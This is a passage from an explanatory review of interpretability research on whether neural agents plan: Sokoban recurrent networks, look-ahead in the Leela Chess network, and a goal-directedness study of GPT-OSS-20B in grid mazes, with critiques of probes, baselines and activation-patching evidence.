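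These results show that the decoded plan affects behavior, since changing it changes what the agent does over a whole episode. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that the intervention acts on individual moves. An agent with a simple rule against entering squares marked "never" would avoid the short path without replanning. When the researchers left out the "never" marks and wrote only the direction, the intervention succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Avoiding marked squares therefore accounts for a good part of the effect on the agent's path.

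A further experiment is harder to explain this way. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels that had the same kind of blocked corridor and that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. In one version of the intervention, they wrote only that the agent would later step onto the entrance square, and nothing about the box beside it. When they made this change in the second layer, the agent solved a large share of the levels by pushing the box aside, a move the network had to derive from a later step in the plan.

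Writing the correct push directly onto the box's square worked no better than random weights in the second layer, but in the third layer it worked much better than writing the agent's later step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in or just after the second layer and finishes by the third. This check could be a local rule, such as not pushing a box onto a square where the agent will need to step. Even a local rule would be more than a direct push, because it would act on a move that the agent has not yet made.

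The timing of these abilities in training gives some further support. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps of training for the first 50 million. The probes became accurate around when the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this would be weak evidence on its own.

### How the network extends and prunes a path

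Probes show what a network stores, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the computation by examining the weights of another DRC(3,3) agent, trained for two billion steps. They began with its channels. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the three layers have 96 channels.

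Many channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 20 channels for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark objects, hold the next action or have no clear meaning.

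Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box must cross it moving right and another must cross it later moving down, a long-term channel holds the downward push until the first box has passed.

Paths grow through kernels, which are small grids of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares. In a simplified form that leaves out the network's gates and its separate layers, the update for the "right" channel at square x is

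R(x) ← S[ a R(x − 1) + a R(x + 1) + b T(x) + E(x) − c O(x) ].

R(x − 1), the channel's value on the square to the left, extends a path forward from a box. R(x + 1), its value on the square to the right, extends a path backward from a target. T(x) collects values from paths that turn at this square. E(x) is the effect of objects such as boxes, targets and walls. O(x) is the total strength of the other directions on the same square, and S keeps the result within limits. The weight a is larger than b, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them.

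Suppose a box has to move right along an open row. E starts one short path at the box and another at the target. Both paths grow by one square on each update, and they meet in the middle. E is negative at the target and at walls, which stops the path from extending past them.

The same kernels also prune paths. In a level twenty squares wide, Taufeeque and colleagues followed a path growing backward from a target. At a junction where it could continue upwards or turn, the path continued upwards because straight extension is stronger, then turned a corner and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which the kernels passed back along the path as they had earlier passed positive values. The upward branch weakened until the other branch at the junction replaced it, and this new branch joined the path coming from the box.

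Two open routes compete through the term −c O(x). On each square, even a slightly stronger direction weakens the others, which increases its lead. This competition is among the short-term channels, so it doesn't interfere with a long-term plan stored for later. The competition might explain why the agent studied by Bush and colleagues sometimes kept its old route after a shorter one opened, since an established path would suppress a new one. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

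### What the researchers tested by intervention

An explanation read from an agent's weights can be convincing even when the parts it describes don't matter, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested several pieces of the mechanism. They first stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next, while letting them recompute whatever they could from the last observation. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on the information the path channels carry between steps.

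They then tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, over 10,000 recorded moves.

| What they altered | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that send the next action to the output | 99.7 |
| Channels that hold the next action on the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5 |
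| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7 |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because raising a channel that sends "up" to the output would make even a purely reactive agent go up. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the choice only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

After comparing the channels with the probes, Taufeeque and colleagues described probes as finding a "predictive, not causal" representation. A probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict, including activity that merely accompanies the plan. That explains the weak result for agent movement, but for box movement the probe did almost as well as the channels. Bush and colleagues' success in steering whole routes also shows that probe weights can carry much of the causal signal.

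The test most relevant to planning changed an obstacle's value instead of a move. In the level with the dead end, the researchers made the negative value at the wall positive. The path no longer retreated, and the network kept a plan that ran through the wall. The researchers repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its activation in one step. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from rules that avoid deadlocks.

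The researchers altered the network's information about whether a route is possible, and its evaluation of the route changed. This answers the objection that interventions only push the agent into moves. But the larger test measured activations rather than the agent's actions, so the evidence that keeping a path changes the agent's move comes from the other experiments.

Knowing the mechanism also helped explain why the agent fails on large zigzag boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a path's activation fades as the path gets longer. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag boards up to 25 squares across instead of 15, a result that a forecast of its behaviour alone would give no reason to expect.

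All these interventions used one trained network. The researchers also trained four others in the same way from different random starting weights, labelled their channels automatically, and looked at the average weights between them. They found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and competition between directions in most of the networks. The structure is common for this design and this game, but its causal role in the other four networks is inferred from their similarity to the first. In the main network, 21 channels have no label, and nobody can yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

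### A race between paths

A network can represent a plan, and even act on it, without having compared it with an alternative. Evidence of such a comparison comes from a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the path channels on the first tick, and within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. So the network represented both alternatives at once and relied on those weights to choose between them.

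It is less clear that the winning plan wins because of its consequences. In another level, the box could reach the target by a 13-square route or a 7-square route, and the agent would normally choose the shorter one. The researchers filled in all but two squares of each route in the network's memory in advance. The network then chose the longer route, because its last stretch was straight and arrived with a stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

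Among routes that reach a target, the network therefore normally picks a short one because it is complete sooner, not because the network adds up the lengths and compares them. The path channels also hold no trace of the penalty for each step. The network does distinguish routes that reach a target from routes that run into a wall, and it drops the second kind, so whether it compares consequences depends on which consequences one means.

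Taufeeque and colleagues also liken the path activations to a value function, because obstacles lower them and targets raise them. They therefore call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. This is a change from their 2024 paper, which found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans. The newer evidence supports the view that the activations reflect whether a route is possible. The evidence that they reflect how good a route is is weaker, because giving the worse route a head start can reverse the network's choice.

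The competition between routes as the agent forms its plan is more useful for predicting its behaviour than the label "goal-directed". This competition suggests that the agent will usually find short routes, but may prefer a longer one that it has already mostly formed.

### Future moves in a chess network

Researchers have disagreed more about the same questions in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its external search. The network stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test one square at a time.

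The test positions were chosen so that the network would probably have to look ahead to solve them. The set started with about 900,000 chess puzzles and excluded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. The conclusion therefore applies only to unusually difficult positions. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

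Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small edit to the board that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the edited board, and let the network finish. If the correct move became much less likely, the replaced numbers must have held information the network needed.

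The third move, counting both players' moves, is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Patching this move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing square, patching the most sensitive other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

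Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the first move. Attention heads copy information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often copied it from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they blocked only this connection, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles. Blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

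Finally, a probe correctly predicted the landing square of the correct third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone does not show whether Leela uses this information, but the patching and blocked-connection experiments show that it does. Neither experiment shows that Leela chooses between lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for this.

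### Look-ahead or long patterns

A critic replied online that all this evidence also fits a network that has learned patterns spanning several moves. One such pattern might be an arrangement of king, rook and knight in which a sacrifice wins. To recognise it, the network must check that the rook will be able to reach a certain square later, which makes that square important to the network and lets a probe find it. On this account, the network still matches the whole arrangement to a learned pattern rather than working out the moves one after another.

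The critic compared Leela's estimates of its winning chances on checkmates it solved and checkmates it missed. If the network chose a first move because it had found checkmate, its estimate should be close to 100%. On composed chess problems with a single winning move, the estimate averaged about 40% for the checkmates it solved and 30% for those it missed. Leela also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although long ones take more calculation.

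One of the paper's authors answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may have got many first moves right because they looked natural, without working out their purpose. The original study had removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve for this reason. The author also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that the results could come from pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, so they disagree less than it first appears. The composed problems are good evidence that Leela doesn't reliably calculate to the end, but they provide little evidence about the filtered puzzles used for the interventions.

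Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was strong when the opponent had captured on the squares of the player's first and third moves, and almost absent when the player's fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved.

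We would expect such unevenness from a collection of learned patterns. But Cruz also found that the same arrangement of captures had similar effects whether it began at the first, third or fifth move, and that some of the same attention heads were involved. Reusing one procedure at several depths is more general than storing each long pattern separately. Both descriptions may be partly right, since the network could be chaining short patterns into longer lines.

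The opponent's replies are hard to explain on either account. Patching the second or fourth move's square had little direct effect when it was a separate square, although probes could decode those moves. A search would normally depend on what the opponent can do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

Cruz then tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which it gave about half its probability to each of two first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is evidence the earlier study lacked, that a later move in one line affects the choice between two present moves. It doesn't show that the network evaluates where each line ends, because two stored patterns could compete in the same way, each weakening when one of its squares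 no longer fits. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly altered rules. Stored patterns should fail wherever the new rule changes the outcome, while a procedure that works out moves might adapt if the network could take the rule into account.

Something else in the network can also override a line of moves that the network represents. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on Leela's forgotten puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or had worked and been overridden. They concluded that it had worked but learned preferences overrode it.

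## A worked case: a language model in grid worlds

The Sokoban and chess networks each learned a single game. A language model learns from text, but it can act as a maze agent if someone describes the maze and asks for a move. Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues studied one such agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They scored its moves, changed its surroundings, decoded its maps and plans, and altered its activations.

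### The set-up

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. It received the whole grid as rows of symbols, one per square, along with a prompt to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. For each move, it wrote some reasoning and then named a direction.

The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side. Each had one of six wall densities, from 0 (open rooms) to 1 (mazes without loops). For each of the thirty combinations of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in total. They stopped a run once the agent had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required.

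The researchers let the agent see the whole grid because, in early trials with partly hidden grids, it ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much larger model, also went back to known dead ends. They kept GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort on "low" because it otherwise did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids, so the results describe how the model behaves when it reasons briefly.

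The main score is the share of optimal moves over a whole run, rather than the share of first moves that go towards the goal. The difference matters less than usual here because the published prompt contains only the current grid, with no record of earlier moves, so each decision is in effect a first move from a new square. But the score still has the usual drawback that the agent's earlier moves affect which squares are counted.

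### Size, walls and distance

Accuracy fell steadily as the grids got larger and denser. The agent made an optimal move every time in open rooms, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes without loops.

Arghal and colleagues compare the agent with an optimal policy but not with a random one. Squares in a loop-free maze have just under two open neighbours on average, so a random legal move is goalward slightly more than half the time. With a baseline of 50%, the corrected score in these mazes is 0.33, against 1 in the open rooms. The agent is clearly better than chance in the mazes, but by less than 66.6% suggests. (This assumes that its decisions are spread evenly over the squares, which they probably aren't.)

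Accuracy also fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal, up to about 20 moves, after which the estimates became noisy. Much of this fall comes from combining grids of different sizes and wall densities. In an open 7×7 grid with a border of walls, no two squares are more than eight moves apart, so the longer distances come mostly from large grids with many walls. When the researchers separated the results by size and density, distance mattered mainly on the 13×13 and 15×15 grids.

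### Turning the grid around

The researchers then changed each grid without changing its difficulty. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected accuracy or the share of runs that reached the goal.

This rules out a large dependence on the original orientation of the grids, but a preference for one direction could still have gone unnoticed. An agent that slightly favours going up would do worse on some grids after rotation and better on others, and these changes would cancel out on average if the starts and goals were placed at random. Comparing accuracy on squares where up is correct with accuracy on squares where down is correct would detect the preference.

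Language models do show such preferences. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested a range of models in partly hidden 19-by-21 grids. An early bias towards going up led to much longer routes, while committing to left or right kept them compact.

### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

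The 75% is based on few moves, because only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal. It also lacks a baseline, because the published table does not give the share of non-optimal moves that went towards the same square when the key was absent.

A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, more than the half we would expect if it had no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key lowered success, but the difference is about four runs in 100 pairs, which is within the margin of error of about 12 points.

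They suggest that the model learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting. The prompt could also be the cause, because it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Calling the object a stone and leaving out that instruction would help separate the two explanations.

### Reading the map

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished. They trained a probe that uses these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running the probe on every square produces a decoded map.

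On 11×11 grids, the map was right for about 75% of squares before reasoning and 60% after. Arghal and colleagues' conference slides break this down by type of square. In the table, "found" is the percentage of squares of each type that the probe labels correctly, and "correct labels" is the percentage of the probe's labels of that type that are right.

| Type of square | Found, before | Found, after | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after |
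|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68 | 68 | 87 | 75 |
| Open floor | 81 | 51 | 74 | 72 |
| Agent | 85 | 55 | 21 | 5 |
| Goal | 83 | 56 | 15 | 4 |

These figures imply that before the model reasons, the probe marks about four squares per map as the agent and five or six as the goal. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes the positions only roughly, but the extra marks could also come from how the probe was trained. An example command in the study's code repository balances the types of square during training, so that the agent appears about as often as walls. If the published probes were trained this way, they would mark too many squares as the agent or the goal even if the model encoded both positions exactly.

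The 75% has no baseline either. On an 11×11 grid, a solid border takes up 40 of the 121 squares, so a probe could get a third of the map right from the coordinates alone.

A linear probe did much worse, at 39% or less, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the map non-linearly. That doesn't follow, because of how they built the probe. Its score for label c on the square (x, y) is

w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c,

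where h is the list of activations and the other letters are learned weights. For any given h, each label's score changes at a constant rate across the grid. The probe therefore cannot mark scattered walls, however the model stores them. Luo and colleagues gave each square its own linear output instead, and read 96.3% of squares correctly from the same model. Always guessing the most common label for each square would have scored about 61%. Their grids were only five squares wide and their prompt listed the squares seen so far, so larger maps may still be harder to read.

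The drop after reasoning shows only that less of the map is readable at one point in the text. The grid is still in the prompt, and the model can attend to it when it outputs its move.

Even a perfect internal map of space would not show that an agent has a goal. Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on grids. One model was trained only to predict the next step of random walks, so nothing in its training required it to go anywhere in particular. It still developed a robust, map-like representation of space.

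### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

The decoded maps help distinguish mistakes caused by false beliefs from other mistakes, which behaviour alone can't do. In the example maze, suppose the agent goes down at the start, which is wrong. If its decoded map shows the wall one square too high, with the gap at the bottom, down is the right move on that map, and the agent is acting sensibly on a false belief. If the decoded map is accurate, the mistake needs another explanation, such as a lack of interest in the goal. The capability-relative measure can't separate these cases because it compares an agent's results with its abilities, not its beliefs.

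Arghal and colleagues computed the optimal moves on both the true grid and the map decoded before reasoning. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% across the five grid sizes were right on the decoded map. They call this the recovery rate, and conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from inaccurate beliefs. These are the results by wall density, in per cent:

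| Wall density | Right on true grid | Right on decoded map | Wrong moves recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Recovery is highest where the agent makes few mistakes and lowest in the mazes, where it makes most of its mistakes. Average recovery is about 51% when each density is weighted by its error rate.

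A blurred decoded map can produce recoveries even when the agent has no false beliefs. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the agent, with open floor all around, so that only a move right is goalward. The agent represents this correctly but sometimes slips, moving up, down or left equally often. The probe places the goal one row too high half the time and one row too low the other half. Slips up and slips down are then each goalward on the decoded map half the time, and slips left never are, so a third of all slips count as recovered.

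The study's figures give reason to suspect this effect. If the agent believed the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid, but they fit it slightly worse at every grid size. On 15×15 grids, 60.1% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, and 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. By this measure, the decoded map explains the agent's moves no better than the true grid does.

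Arghal and colleagues attribute the worse fit to having to choose only one square each for the agent and the goal. They report in their slides that the maps account for more moves when the three, five or ten most likely squares are allowed. But each extra candidate also makes a wrong move more likely to count as right, so the improvement is hard to interpret without a random comparison.

A valuable control would be a simulated agent that follows the shortest route on the true grid but slips at random as often as the model does. Its mistakes would have nothing to do with beliefs, so its recovery rate on the same decoded maps would be the rate that blur alone produces. Only the amount by which the model's recovery rate exceeds that would be evidence of false beliefs.

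### Right facts, wrong moves

An agent can also have an accurate map and aim for the goal, but fail to find the route or to follow it. Luo and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B. In their partly hidden grids, the model chose a suboptimal move in 37.7% of positions. In nearly all of these, a linear probe on its activations still ranked the best move first. They trained the probe on shortest-path distances, so some of the ranking may come from the probe rather than the model, but an inaccurate map is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors.

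Newer models show a similar pattern when researchers ask them about the facts. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested eighteen systems on 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other tasks. Seventeen of the systems pick from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, and the other is the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol. For each situation, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked.

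GPT-6.1 Sol chose a correct action 88.4% of the time. In 85.2% of its errors, it had answered every factual question correctly. In general, the more accurate a system was, the more of its errors were of this kind.

Li and colleagues warn that such errors are not always failures to decide, because their questions may leave out a fact needed for the decision. On the household tasks, giving one system its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts raised accuracy by at most 5, so it mostly lacked a subgoal rather than facts. Household tasks differ too much from mazes for this finding to overturn the recovery result, but it does make it risky to assume that a capable model's mistakes come from false beliefs.

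### Plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations. They trained a four-layer decoder network on 3,000 runs. The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't build a route by extending its own earlier predictions.

In the conference version of the paper, the decoder got the next move right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after. An earlier version reported 40.3% and 53.9%. For longer sequences, accuracy fell after reasoning. In the earlier version, the decoder got all of the first four moves right in 13% of cases before reasoning and 9% after, and all of the first five in 6% and 3%. Beyond about eight moves, accuracy was close to zero both before and after reasoning. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from a longer plan towards the next action.

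We would expect the rise for the next move, since the model has by then written down its choice. The result for longer sequences is potentially more interesting because it suggests that the model represents some kind of route before it writes anything, but the comparison is only with random guessing, which gets four moves right 0.4% of the time. That is a weak baseline because real routes seldom double back and often run straight. In the earlier version, when the decoder got the first move right before reasoning, it got each of the next three right about 69% of the time. A decoder given only the first move, or only the rough direction of the goal, might come close to that by predicting a straight line.

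A better test would compare the original decoder with one that sees only the positions of the agent and the goal, and would include maps that require a detour. If the original decoder predicted the detour before the model had written any reasoning, that would be much better evidence of a plan.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the model used the information the probes read, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept pairs that shared no optimal move and in which the model chose correctly both times. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's, either at the grid squares or at the points where they had read the maps and plans.

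Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so the all-layer result is less informative than it sounds. The single-layer result means that no tested layer controls the choice alone. The other layers still carry the original information, and the model can read the original grid again while it reasons. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, writing into one layer redirected whole routes. The decoded maps and plans may still reflect something the language model uses, but the study provides no evidence that changing them changes where the model goes.

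Stronger edits may have larger effects. Luo and colleagues learned how GPT-OSS-20B's activations shift when a blocked square changes the value of a move, then added a magnified version of that shift at one layer. This changed 16.9% of the model's decisions. The model succeeded on 64 of 100 maps, up from 58, but the increase could be due to chance.

While it reasons, the model may compare routes in writing, or it may start with a rough direction and correct it. Measuring it only once before the reasoning and once after can't show which.

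### The measurements still to make

Three parts of the full procedure are missing, and the published runs and activations make all of them easier to add.

The simplest approach is to score only first moves. Each run has one, but the ten runs on a grid share a starting position, so there are 300 positions, or 60 for each grid size. With an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each size, and splitting the positions by distance would widen it. New starting squares in the same grids would help, but new grids would help more.

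The second is to measure the agent's preference during its reasoning. A tester could cut the written reasoning off after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length, ask for a move immediately, and repeat this often enough to estimate each move's probability. Grouping the answers by distance to the goal would give the missing table of distance against computation step. An interrupted model may answer oddly, so the test should also include runs with the full reasoning.

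The third is to run comparison agents through the same analysis. These should include the shortest-path agent with random slips and an agent that plans on a blurred map. The slipping agent has no false beliefs, while the blurred-map agent makes mistakes only because of false beliefs, so a recovery rate is useful only if it differs between the two.

All the main results come from one small model at its lowest reasoning setting. Luo and colleagues retested parts of the account on the same model and on two others, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole procedure on a larger or newer model. A stronger model might make so few mistakes on these grids that there would be nothing to recover, and the test would need harder mazes.
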